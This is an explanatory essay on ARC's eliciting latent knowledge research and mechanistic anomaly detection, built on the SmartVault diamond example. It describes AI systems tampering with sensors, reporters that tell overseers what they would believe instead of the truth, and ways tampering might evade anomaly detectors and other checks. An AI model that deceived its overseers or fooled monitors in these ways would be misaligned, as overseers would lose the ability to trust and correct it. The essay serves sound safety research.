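# Whether Simple Honest Answers and Anomaly Flags Are Enough to Prevent AI Catastrophe

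## An AI that knows more than its cameras show

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world when its overseers cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for ways to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. People judge an AI largely by its results, which they see through cameras, logs, test scores and other measurements. A capable enough system could make those measurements look good without achieving the results they are meant to track.

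One proposal for dealing with this has two parts. First, overseers get the system to answer simple factual questions honestly in situations like those in its training. Second, they install a detector that flags any good-looking result that came about for an unusual reason. Defenders of the proposal think this is enough to prevent catastrophe because a hidden catastrophe cannot happen in the usual way, so it would set off the detector. Both parts come from the same thought experiment about a diamond.

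### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, the motors and locks it uses to act. Its owner can watch the room through the camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

This AI is built around a predictor. From what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good. People define "good" by rating forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings so that the search can run without a person watching every video.

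Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are too complicated, and those are the reason for using an AI. A person can still judge a complicated plan by watching the video forecast of its outcome, and will rate the plan highly if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

Several kinds of plan end in that same video. One keeps the robber out, another lets the diamond be stolen and leaves a fake in its place, and another feeds the camera a picture of a diamond. The search rates plans only by their forecasts, which look alike here, so it does not favor the honest plan. Making sensors show a good outcome that did not happen is called sensor tampering, and it can arise without anyone designing the AI to deceive.

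More sensors would help, such as cameras that watch one another, and so would more attentive raters. Christiano and colleagues think these measures are worth taking but do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat them. They also see something dangerous and unstable in needing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

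### Asking the predictor

The predictor may be a better source of information than the camera. To forecast correctly what a falsified camera will show, the predictor has to account for the falsification somewhere in its calculation. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, even though the video never shows it.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "know" and use informal tests instead. Roughly, the fact must concern something real outside the model, some feature of the model's computation must reliably track that fact, and the tracking must be part of why the model predicts well. A predictor that correctly predicts the tampered video because it represents the tampering would pass these tests.

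So they add a part that answers questions, called the reporter. The predictor first figures out what is going on and then turns that into a video. The reporter shares the first step but turns the result into an answer in words. A rater looking at a flawless video could ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room, and could reject the plan if the answer was no, without understanding how the trick worked.

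The reporter has to learn this from examples with correct answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. The simplest training method in the report therefore puts a weak AI in charge of the vault, whose plans raters can easily follow from the video and the list of actions. The AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that the raters notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

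### Two reporters that fit the same data

That training could produce two quite different reporters. To show how, the report assumes a simplified predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. It assumes that the people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

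The overseers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which searches the predictor's points for the diamond, looks up which human category its location belongs to, and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* ignores the points and works out what a person would believe after seeing only the opening of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the rest.

Training cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *s* be the state of affairs the predictor has inferred, *v* the whole video, *a* the actions and *q* the question. The direct translator computes T(*s*, *q*), and the human simulator computes H(*v*, *a*, *q*). Training penalises any difference between the reporter's answer and a human label *y*. In every training case the human understood what happened, so the truthful answer matches the label and T(*s*, *q*) = *y*. The label is also what a human concluded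 from the video and the actions, so H(*v*, *a*, *q*) = *y*. Both reporters therefore make no errors in training, however much data of the same kind is added.

If a robber carries the diamond out in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the weak AI hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens while the camera is running, the rater sees the photograph go up, and both reporters answer that the camera no longer shows the room. Their answers differ only when a strong AI replaces the camera's picture with a fake that a person watching can't detect. Then the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is on the pedestal, since that is what the person would think. This case is missing from the training data because no rater could have labelled it correctly.

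That assumes perfect labels. If the raters make a mistake, the simulator copies it and the translator does not, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would find. They want methods that work even in the worst case, so they keep looking as long as a simulator is possible. If training does produce a simulator, the search for plans is no safer than before, because a plan that fools the rater will produce a reassuring answer as well as a good video.

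### Which questions, and in which situations

The report's goal is *narrow elicitation*, which means getting answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. Under this goal, the reporter does not have to explain everything, and important events may take place that people have no way to ask about.

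"Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" are both narrow questions. The chair question is narrow even for an AI that models the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no single object that corresponds to a chair. If nothing happened to the chair, the answer should be yes. If someone secretly swapped it for a copy, answering that it is the same chair and that nothing happened to it is plainly wrong, however good the copy and however strange the means of the swap.

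"How good are the consequences of action A?" is far from a simple question, because judging the far future may take facts and concepts that people do not yet have. "Is that really a strawberry?" is not simple either if the AI has built the object from scratch, because people have no settled view of which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry. Asking where the object came from is more useful. People can trace an ordinary strawberry to the plant it was picked from, the seed that plant grew from, and the older plant that produced the seed, back to a time before the AI did anything strange.

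Two answers in the same conversation can fall on different sides of the boundary. In a hypothetical conversation, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. Alice asks him for a random number and he says 7. She asks for the capital of France and he says Paris. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation for the 7, since people can't explain such a choice more fully anyway. But a person would explain the second answer by saying that Bob learned the fact and is inclined to answer honestly. If a machine computed the answer and made him say it, that explanation is false, and a reporter that gives it has failed.

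All of this concerns which questions the overseers ask. The combined proposal adds a later sense of "narrow", in which the overseers believe the answers only where the model works as it did in training. Xu, who co-wrote the report, explained the reasoning behind such a limit in an interview with Filan (2023). In training, people can measure whether a model's behaviour has acceptable consequences. Those measurements are evidence about a new situation only if the model still uses the same kinds of reasoning. If it has switched to another kind, Xu would take it offline.

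In the vault example, this restriction means that less depends on the reporter. As long as the diamond appears on camera because it is there, the translator and the simulator give the same answer, so the overseers don't need to know which one they have trained.

A question can be narrow in the report's sense even when the situation is unfamiliar. If a robber arrives with a machine that nobody has seen before, the meaning of "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is still clear, but the predictor may be working in a way it never did in training. The combined proposal therefore limits both the questions and the circumstances in which an answer counts.

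### Unusual inputs and unusual workings

To apply the limit on circumstances, overseers need a way to tell whether the model is still working as it did before. The candidate method is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022).

Ordinary anomaly detection is an old idea, which Xu explains with a widget factory. The owner does not know exactly what makes a widget bad but knows that the average widget is good. So the factory measures every widget, and the owner does not sell any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same logic to the process by which a model arrives at its output.

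The Alignment Research Center's post defines this a little more precisely. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that depends on the model's output for an input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted training set, *f*(*x*) varies around its average, E[*f*], and something in the model's workings explains the variation. For a new input *x*\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from those same normal reasons and how much comes from new ones, though computing this split is harder than defining it.

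Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from spotting unusual inputs, and each can flag a case that the other does not. Suppose a model has learned to add, and someone gives it two numbers larger than any in its training data. A detector of unusual inputs would flag them. But the model adds them with the same algorithm as always, so Xu thinks a mechanistic detector should not flag them.

The opposite case is a model that handles an endless stream of inputs from the same source and attacks its overseers about once in a billion times. The input that precedes an attack can be as ordinary as the rest, in which case an input detector would not flag it. But a mechanistic detector should fire if the process that produces the attack never ran in the million or so clean cases the overseers used to define normal behaviour.

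Researchers can so far only hope that mechanistic anomaly detection will work. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account of the agenda, describes it as an optional ingredient that has mostly been set aside for now, and reports that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### The combined procedure

Before the vault goes into service, the overseers train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. They also assemble a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared safe and in which they are confident that nobody had tampered with anything. The workings of the model on that set supply the *normal reason* for a good-looking forecast. After that, every new plan goes through the same steps:

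1. **Ask.** The predictor forecasts the outcome, and the overseers put narrow questions to the reporter. Is the diamond on the pedestal? Is the camera showing what is in the room? A bad answer rules the plan out.
2. **Check for an anomaly.** If the forecast and the answers are good, the detector tests whether they arose for the normal reason.
3. **Accept, or stop and investigate.** If they did, the plan goes ahead. If they did not, the overseers halt it and look into the case.

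The response to a flag depends on what the detector is used for. If a system has turned against its operators, the Alignment Research Center suggests in its post shutting it down and retraining it on the flagged case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) applies the idea to anomalous training signals, which people can then investigate or discard. The vault's owner can refuse the plan until someone has examined it.

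Three plans show what would happen if every part worked as intended but training had produced a human simulator. A plan that locks the door before the robber arrives gets a good forecast and good answers for the normal reason, and goes ahead. A plan that visibly covers the lens with a photograph fails at the first step, since even a human simulator answers that the camera no longer shows the room. A plan that seamlessly replaces the camera's picture gets a good forecast and a false "yes" from the reporter, so only the anomaly check can stop it. If the check flags the plan, the overseers learn only that the diamond would appear on camera for an unusual reason, not that anyone has stolen it.

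## The argument that a hidden catastrophe must have an unusual cause

Whether asking and flagging are enough depends on whether every catastrophe that gets past the questions, as the seamless camera fake does, would set off the detector. Researchers at ARC made the case that it would in several pieces of writing and an interview. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. A catastrophe either shows up in the answers to simple questions, or it is hidden.
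2. Hiding it takes extra work, and that work breaks the normal causal story of why things look fine.
3. The extra work appears in the model as a different internal process.
4. A detector can separate that process from harmless novelty at a bearable rate of false alarms.
5. The flag comes in time for overseers to act.

If all five are true, overseers who ask simple questions and stop at every flag can prevent the catastrophe. If any one is false, a catastrophe could pass both checks, its flag could get lost among false alarms, or it could happen before anyone can respond.

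The argument covers only catastrophes that the model predicts. A disaster that neither the model nor its overseers predicted would not show up in the model's answers or its internal computations.

### Why simple questions might be enough

Premise 1 has content because it relies on the idea that simple questions cover everything that has to go right for now. The premise would be empty if "hidden" just meant "missing from the answers".

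Christiano and colleagues compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. An AI can protect a diamond without knowing what its owner will do with it. It could likewise keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser without knowing what they will eventually want. People can leave the hard questions about what makes a future good to their later selves.

This also covers borderline cases, so the reporter has to be right only when the answer is clear. When the world is going well, people can easily tell whether their neighbours are alive and healthy. If that has become unclear, something has already gone wrong, and overseers can reject the plan without settling the question.

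The rule is so cautious that it would also reject a future in which people had freely chosen some change that made "alive" or "healthy" hard to apply. Christiano and colleagues accept this drawback temporarily, for a period in which AI systems mostly do the basics while people decide what they want.

Manipulation is a harm that fits neither half of premise 1. An AI could gradually talk a person who is alive, fed and physically unharmed into goals the person would now reject. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation separately.

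### Leaving the hard questions to later people

An AI still has to choose between actions whose effects reach far beyond tomorrow, and "How good are those effects?" is not a simple question. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way around this that they call indirect normativity. Instead of stating what is good, overseers define it as whatever certain people would conclude after a long chain of delegation. For a single user, the procedure goes like this:

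1. The AI considers many possible worlds, for instance one for each action it could take now. Most of them contain people whom the user might trust with the next decision. One candidate is the user tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another is the user tomorrow if it doesn't.
2. The user asks simple questions about the candidates. Did this person eat today? Did anyone shoot them? Are they really who they appear to be? If one candidate missed a meal and the other didn't, the user will probably prefer the one who ate. Call the user's choice H₁.
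3. H₁ then chooses H₂ from the same set of worlds. Nobody can put questions to H₁, who lives in the future, so the AI predicts what H₁ would say.
4. H₂ chooses H₃ in the same way, and the chain continues for a long time.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Let *u*ₜ(*h*) be how much delegate Hₜ would like to hand the decision to person *h*. Then Hₜ₊₁ is the candidate with the highest *u*ₜ(*h*). Since the AI can't be certain what its actions will lead to, a realistic version would choose between probability distributions over people, scoring each by the expected rating from a delegate drawn at random from the previous step. Christiano and colleagues expect problems in combining the ratings but think people can solve them.

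The user only has to judge whether they would trust someone a day in the future, and never has to judge the far future itself. By default, that person is their own near-future self, though they may choose someone else if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. They can also get help, for example from two AI systems that debate which candidate is better and support their cases with answers to simple questions. Delegates far along the chain may understand things the user does not, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally.

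Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions behind the procedure:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems to wait while future humans work out what is good, and doing the basics in the meantime doesn't stop the AI from acquiring resources.
- The AI can reason about what people want and what they will say, at least at the level of the reasoning in the 2021 report.
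- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason at that level too.

The AI has to keep people safe and gain influence that they can use once they have decided what to do. It doesn't have to predict in any detail what distant delegates will conclude. An AI seeking power for itself would face a similar task, since it would have to gather resources for its later copies to use. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect an equally capable AI to do the same for people, provided it reasons competently about humans and honestly answers questions about predicted futures.

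Small errors could add up along the chain until it goes badly wrong. They answer that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's everyday choices already affect who they will be tomorrow. They don't claim to know that it ends well. They offer the chain to illustrate why simple questions might suffice, not as a precise or necessarily desirable definition of an AI's goals.

The illustration supports the combined proposal less than it supports the original idea. Delegation requires honest answers about a huge range of possible worlds, many of them unlike anything in training. Under the combined proposal, overseers trust the answers only where the model works as it did in training. They might get usable answers about tomorrow but anomaly flags for much of what happens later.

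### Doubts about people's judgement

Some readers of the 2021 report doubted that it was safe to rely this heavily on overseers' ordinary judgement, even when the overseers know the facts. One objected online that there is no single state of "knowing all the facts", because people can reach different judgements depending on how they are informed. The commenter accepted that on some matters people reach the same judgement however they learn the facts. Where they don't, the commenter wanted an AI to notice that people are judging badly and give their opinion less weight.

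Christiano replied that the AI only has to avoid unambiguously bad answers, which is a lower standard than the objection assumes. An answer is probably acceptable if a person could defensibly agree with it under some presentation of the facts. He added that the reporter never has to say how good an outcome is. People might disagree even about whether the diamond stayed in the room, but he thought that was a fairly different situation. He granted that many reasonable objections to the sufficiency argument remained, and asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently and a wrong judgement by the AI would be catastrophic.

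The commenter answered that people do sometimes make catastrophic judgements, and that these would be such cases. Occasional cases might be tolerable, but an AI that searches for plans people will approve of may push its proposals towards the limits of human judgement, where such mistakes are more common.

Christiano's reply works well for questions about a diamond or a pulse, where clever presentation can do little to change the answer. It works less well for choosing a delegate, because the user has to weigh the answers and form a preference. Another reader worried that some people want to hurt others to get ahead. Better facts would not change that, so the procedure depends heavily on the assumption that the people in the chain are reasonable.

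### Faking a picture of safe people

Premise 2 comes from asking how people could look safe when they are not. The normal story is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living ordinary lives, and working sensors recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list six other histories that could leave the same recording. They explain for the moving picture and the controlled neurons why the result would look normal only if someone made it so, and the same reasoning extends to the rest:

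| What is really happening | What the recording could show if nobody took further trouble | What makes it look normal |
|---|---|---|
| The data does not come from the camera | Anything, or nothing | Someone feeds in footage of ordinary life |
| The camera's light detectors have failed | Darkness or noise | Someone supplies the missing picture |
| The camera works but points at a moving picture of a person | Almost anything | Someone works hard to make the picture show normal business |
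| The human shapes are automata | Stiff or strange movements | Someone builds them to pass for people |
| The people are actors | Signs of how they really feel | Someone trains them to look happy |
| The original people are there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons | A much wider range of behaviour than usual | Someone operates the neurons to imitate each person's usual behaviour |

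Each history in the list breaks the normal chain of events at a different link, starting with the stored data and moving to the camera, the thing in front of it, and finally a person's brain. Someone then has to do extra work to restore the normal appearance.

A recording of a catastrophe is unlikely to look right by luck, because there are far more ways for it to look wrong. If twenty sensors each had an even chance of showing that all was well, independently of the others, they would all do so about once in a million times.

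Some failures look normal without anyone's help, as when a gauge sticks at its last healthy reading. "Extra work" is therefore too strong if it means that someone must have planned the deception. But the reading has still lost its normal cause, because it no longer depends on the person, and this change matters more to the argument than any effort behind it.

As with the secretly swapped chair, the reporter only has to avoid giving the normal story and doesn't have to explain the trick. If a kidnapper leaves a double who looks the same as the victim on camera, Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance" as the explanation of the resemblance.

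### Why ARC does not rely on more sensors

Overseers could instead try to add enough sensors that no fake can satisfy them all. A person who visits the vault and writes a report can serve as one useful sensor. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about a case in which the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes situations in which several more elaborate suggestions from other researchers would fail. It argues only that these failures are possible, without estimating how likely they are, and it acknowledges that the suggestions may work in practice.

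Overseers could keep a second set of sensors secret from the predictor and show its readings only to the people who label the training data. The labellers would then notice some tampering that the main camera missed. But the reporter could become a better-informed human simulator, learning to predict the secret sensors' readings too and answering as a person who had seen them all would. The AI might also find the extra sensors, or infer their locations from the overseers' habits.

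Another suggestion is to train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, so that overseers could ask about many sensors they never built. But every description in the training data would belong to a real sensor. Given the description of one that doesn't exist, a well-informed model might conclude that something odd had happened to the data and base its prediction on that. And if the AI tampers with every sensor it finds, the accurate answer to "What would this sensor have shown?" may be the falsified reading.

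No possible sensor would help against some kinds of tampering. In one of ARC's examples, tiny machines take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If someone breaks an egg to check, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

Overseers might also investigate afterwards. A second AI could design an experiment to reveal any deception, perhaps by telling them how to build an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. This fails if the first AI controls the equipment that runs the experiment or the instruments that record the result. The experiment could also cause the tampering it seems to uncover. If an AI can produce alarming results in any room, such results don't show that anything was wrong beforehand.

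A possible remedy is to count only short experiments, assuming that exposing an old deception takes fewer steps than staging a new one. The Alignment Research Center gives a formula under which this fails. Suppose that after 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering, undoing and revealing it takes *N* steps. A simple job of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. After 3,100 steps of tampering, undoing the work takes 300, longer than doing the simple 200-step job from scratch, so the most thoroughly falsified room can look safer than an untouched one.

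The last suggestion relies on covert tampering being similar to obvious tampering. An AI that feeds a camera a picture of a diamond could presumably feed it something absurd by changing a few steps, so overseers could look for plans that a small change would turn into obvious fakery. But some plans may be too brittle for this method to work. ARC imagines an AI that first computes a hash, a short code that changes if any action changes, from its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions ever fail to match the code. Changing one action would shut the AI down, so overseers would see no tampering. A less contrived plan might be brittle because its early steps have to prepare for the exact steps that come later.

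These examples show why someone might still hope that anomaly detection works where sensors fail. A real egg makes a sound when struck and has a yolk because it is an egg, but a fake one needs machines that detect the blow and respond to it. A more convincing fake requires more activity that doesn't occur in the normal case.

### From extra work to a timely flag

That extra activity helps the overseers only if it leaves a trace in the model. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes two ways to explain why a model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. The first is that training made the model's predictions match reality, where diamonds tend to stay where they are. The second is a mechanistic explanation of how these particular weights turn these inputs into that prediction. A simple model might have a built-in rule that objects persist, while a complex one might compute how light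 reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms.

In Premise 3, "a different internal process" means a different mechanistic explanation. A model that simulates atoms applies the same rules to an honest camera and a falsified one, so overseers can't just look for unfamiliar code. The difference would have to lie in what the rules are applied to and how that produces the forecast. ARC makes a similar point about a model that turns against its overseers. The same parts of the model may be active before and after it turns, but different mechanisms explain the variation in its behavior. In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so this premise rested on intuition about examples.

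Even if tampering leaves a trace, harmless events may leave traces that look just as new. Filan asked Xu whether bad behaviour and anomalous mechanisms really coincide, in both directions, and Xu called this "the heart of the issue". Premise 4 concerns one of those directions, false alarms. For example, a model whose trusted data all predates 2024 might trigger a flag just because the date has changed.

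Xu is most hopeful when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. If overseers have a million trusted inputs, a process that never appeared in them probably occurs at a rate not much above one in a million. Flagging every input that involves a new process should then cause false alarms at roughly that rate, and collecting more data would lower that rate.

The estimate is reassuring for one process but not for many together. Suppose a thousand harmless processes each occur once in a million cases. The trusted set would miss about 37 percent of them by chance, and about one new case in 2,700 would involve one of the missing processes. Xu's hope therefore also depends on models using a limited number of general methods to handle varied inputs, so that most new inputs don't involve new processes. Inputs from a changed world are harder to address, because the trusted set gives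 no such estimate for them.

Premise 5 is easiest to defend for a system like the vault, which forecasts the result of a plan before carrying it out, so overseers can refuse a flagged plan in time. For an AI that acts more directly, Filan suggested that the detector might catch it planning an attack before the attack began, and Xu agreed that this was one reason to watch the AI's reasoning. This doesn't establish how much time there would be between the detection and the attack.

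Stopping the system may not be enough either. The Alignment Research Center warns that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. In others, overseers may not know what the system should have done, even after examining the flagged case, so they could not retrain it properly.

### How confident the researchers were

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought there was "a good chance" that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but they gave no number. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. Those estimates are for finding a method that gets honest answers, not for whether honest answers would then be enough.

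They also thought honest answers alone would not be enough, because an AI trained on a perfect signal built from those answers might still behave well in training and catastrophically afterwards. They expected the techniques that solve ELK to help with this problem too, and ARC's later work on anomaly detection is based on the same hope.

By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center was "tentatively optimistic" that anomaly detection could solve ELK if researchers could find explanations for a model's key behaviours. It also thought there was a good chance that no plan, including its own, could find them.

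Xu was no more certain in 2023, when he told Filan that checking whether a model has stopped working as it did in training might or might not be easier than checking directly for deception. He also wanted the detector to respond to why a person looks safe on camera but not to how the AI kept that person safe, and he thought this distinction might not make sense at all.

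## A stolen diamond and falsified cameras

The SmartVault should be the easiest case for the argument, because the owner cares about one object, the question about it is clear, and a thief who wants to go unnoticed has to keep a single picture unchanged. In the Alignment Research Center's November 2022 post, Christiano used the vault to argue that no theft can keep that picture unchanged in the normal way, and then sketched a procedure for catching the thief.

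### Three thefts that leave the same picture

Suppose the predictor simulates the vault atom by atom. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one video frame to the next because its atoms stay in the same arrangement and keep reflecting light in the same pattern, which the camera records. The atoms stay in place because each sits in a deep energy well, so small knocks don't dislodge it.

In one case, a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. The diamond's atoms may still have the same arrangement, but the picture no longer depends on light reflected from them.

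Another thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. This time the camera works, and it records light from a real object on the pedestal. But the atoms on the pedestal are now arranged differently. The picture stays the same only because the thief studied how the diamond looked and built a fake that reflects light in almost the same way.

The last thief brings a replica with every atom in the correct position. The explanation still seems to hold, since the arrangement is the same before and after the swap, but the reason it is the same has changed. Normally, the arrangement lasts because nothing disturbs it strongly enough to push the atoms out of their wells. Here the thief causes an enormous disturbance by removing every atom from the room, and the arrangement is the same only because someone engineered the replica to match.

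To detect a theft in which a replica replaces the diamond, the overseers' explanation has to include why the arrangement of atoms lasts. If it stopped at "light reflects off atoms arranged like this", it would also cover the replica, and the detector would not flag the theft. A cruder predictor with a built-in rule that objects persist might make this easier. It would represent the swap as one object leaving and another arriving, so the rule would no longer explain the picture.

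### When the normal reason survives

Christiano thinks it may be fundamentally impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If a robber's action left that reason intact, Christiano finds it plausible to define the action as "not stealing the diamond".

This makes the claim true by definition, but the definition may not match what the owner cares about. It could be too strict and count a harmless act as theft, or too loose and count a real loss as harmless.

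Christiano (2022), in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, applies the same kind of definition to strawberries. People recognise a strawberry by properties that usually occur together, such as its shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. Something on a plate counts as a strawberry if it has those properties and if every explanation that covers at least 99.9999 percent of their co-occurrence in the trusted data also covers this object. He works out what that would mean for several objects:

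| Object on the plate | Why it has the usual properties | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation from a laboratory | Someone designed it to look and taste right | Not a strawberry |
| An atom-for-atom replica | A machine copied them | Not a strawberry |
| A berry from a plant with a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome | The genes work normally, but someone put that combination together | Not a strawberry |
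| A berry that a robot picked in a field | It grew in the usual way and nothing has damaged it | A strawberry |
| A picked berry that got smashed and then carefully rebuilt | The rebuilding restored them | Not a strawberry |

The definition follows an object's history, so even a perfect copy does not count as the same object. Christiano first thought this was a bug but later decided it was exactly right. For example, if he asks an AI to move him somewhere, he does not want it to kill him and instantly put a perfect copy at the destination.

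One reader would accept the copy, reasoning that a person is an information system, which a perfect copy would preserve.

They disagree about what matters in survival, and more facts about atoms would not settle it. If the reader is right, the definition is too strict and flags a journey that the traveller would have approved. But if Christiano is right, the flag prevents a killing that no examination of the copy could reveal afterwards. The strict definition is therefore safer, as long as someone can review and approve a flagged plan. The traveller would have to give that approval beforehand, since a copy with the same memories and opinions is a poor judge of whether the original should have died.

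A definition that is too loose would be more dangerous. Suppose a fraudster forges a sale and becomes the diamond's registered owner. The diamond stays on its pedestal and appears on camera for the normal reason, so by Christiano's definition nobody has stolen it, though its former owner would consider it stolen. The definition covers only what the steady picture depends on. The owner could add a narrow question about the register, with its own trusted records and normal reason, but someone has to think of asking it.

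Christiano's argument depends little on the exact meaning of "steal". He says he is ultimately concerned with realistic situations in which people appear to be safe, and he expects a similar account to apply to them.

### Scoring a new case

A real model is unlikely to have a single reason for the steady picture. It might use a thousand separate heuristics. Tampering may also be among the reasons, because the model can assign it some probability even if none took place in the trusted data. An explanation of the model's behaviour would then list many mechanisms without marking which are bad.

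Christiano's procedure assumes the worst about that list, within the limits of what the overseers know. In the simplest version there are *N* separate reasons, and reason *k* produces a good-looking picture with probability *p*ₖ. The overseers then do the following:

1. **Explain the trusted data.** Find the reasons and how much each contributes.
2. **Choose ε.** This is a small number that the overseers are confident is larger than the total share of all bad reasons. Their confidence comes from the care they took in preparing the data.
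3. **Keep the plausible sets.** A set *S* of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, which means that the *p*ₖ in *S* add up to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ), where the sum in the second bracket runs over all *N* reasons.
4. **Score the new case.** Work out how much of the new good-looking result each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest figure. If it is low, flag the case.

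The procedure works without labels because the set of all truly good reasons is always one of the sets the overseers keep. The bad reasons together make up less than ε, so removing them all leaves at least 1 − ε. The overseers don't know which set it is, but the lowest score can't be higher than that set's score. If tampering alone produced the picture, the truly good reasons explain none of it, and the lowest score is zero.

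Suppose that in the trusted data the diamond appears safe for one of three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.90), the vault stops a thief (0.0995), or the cameras have been tampered with (0.0005). With ε = 0.001, a set of reasons has to account for at least 0.999 of the probability.

| Set of reasons | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0000 | Yes |
| No attempt, theft stopped | 0.9995 | Yes |
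| No attempt, tampering | 0.9005 | No |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 0.1000 | No |
| Any one reason alone | 0.90 at most | No |

Suppose that under a new plan, the diamond would appear safe because of tampering. The set of all three reasons fully explains this, but the other remaining set, which leaves out tampering, explains none of it. The lowest score is therefore 0, and the detector flags the plan. If the diamond would appear safe because the vault stops a thief or because the night is quiet, both sets include the reason, so the lowest score is 1 and the plan goes ahead.

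In this example, ε does not need to be exact, since any value from 0.0005 up to just under 0.0995 gives the same verdicts. With a smaller ε, every plausible set would include tampering, so the detector would not flag it. With a larger one, a plausible set could leave out stopped thefts, so the detector would flag every successful defence.

This fails when one of the reasons is rare but harmless. Suppose that 0.0004 of the 0.0995 comes from thieves who get locked in by an old fire door, and that the explanation lists this as a separate reason. A set of reasons without the fire door still accounts for 0.9996, so the overseers keep that set. The next time the fire door saves the diamond, the set explains nothing and the score is 0, just as it is for tampering. Adjusting ε would not help, because the fire door is rarer than tampering, so any ε large enough to catch tampering also flags the door.

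Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, each a slightly different reason why objects stay where they are, and ε is one in a billion. A plausible set can leave out any one kind, so the detector would flag every ordinary case that depends on a single kind.

He considers these false alarms mild and manageable. Overseers could make ε smaller, if they can be sure that tampering is rarer than the new value. Or they could ask the AI for a distribution of plans in which each reason occurs about as often as usual. A set that leaves out a billionth of the reasons would then miss only about a billionth of the plans, while a batch of plans that all rely on tampering would still score zero. He sees a much more severe problem in honest defences of a kind that never appeared in the trusted data.

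### Why the reasons must be fixed in advance

The scores also depend on what counts as one reason. In the example, the overseers had to include or leave out "nobody tries to steal it" as a whole. Suppose they could divide it after seeing the new case.

Suppose nobody comes near the vault tonight, but there is a moth on the wall. Someone splits the explanation "nobody tries to steal it" into "nobody tries and there is no moth" and "nobody tries and there is a moth". If the second accounts for only one case in a million, a set of explanations that omits it still explains 0.999999 of the trusted data. The overseers have to keep that set, and it doesn't explain tonight's picture, so the detector flags tonight even though nobody tried to steal the diamond. Every night has some rare feature, so the detector would flag every night.

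Christiano makes this point about any event that is true of the new case but rare in training. The November post instead warns that, with a free choice of reasons, one could always find a plausibly good one that does explain the case. That would matter if overseers took the highest score, but they take the lowest, so the result is a constant alarm. In both versions, the verdict depends on how someone divided up the reasons rather than on how the picture came about.

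Overseers therefore need something like a sum whose terms they can keep or drop. They must not be able to train an unrestricted classifier that sorts individual cases into good and bad. Christiano describes two ways to enforce this restriction and thinks both are plausible.

The first is to ignore assumptions that an explanation doesn't need. The explanation of why an undisturbed diamond looks steady doesn't depend on there being no moth. Someone can add "there is no moth" to it, but the reasoning still holds when a moth is present, so the explanation should still count as explaining tonight's picture.

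The second is to choose a single explanation first and then allow only parts of it. If that explanation doesn't include moths, "nobody tries and there is no moth" is not one of its parts.

ARC's original approach in 2021 was simpler. It would look for the simplest explanation that covered most of the trusted data, and hoped this would leave out rare oddities such as tampering. In 2022, Christiano still thought this worked better than other ways of constraining the reporter, but he did not think it always worked. The newer methods have their own drawback, because they need a definition of "explanation" precise enough to show what an explanation's parts are and which assumptions it uses.

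### One cause behind two sensors

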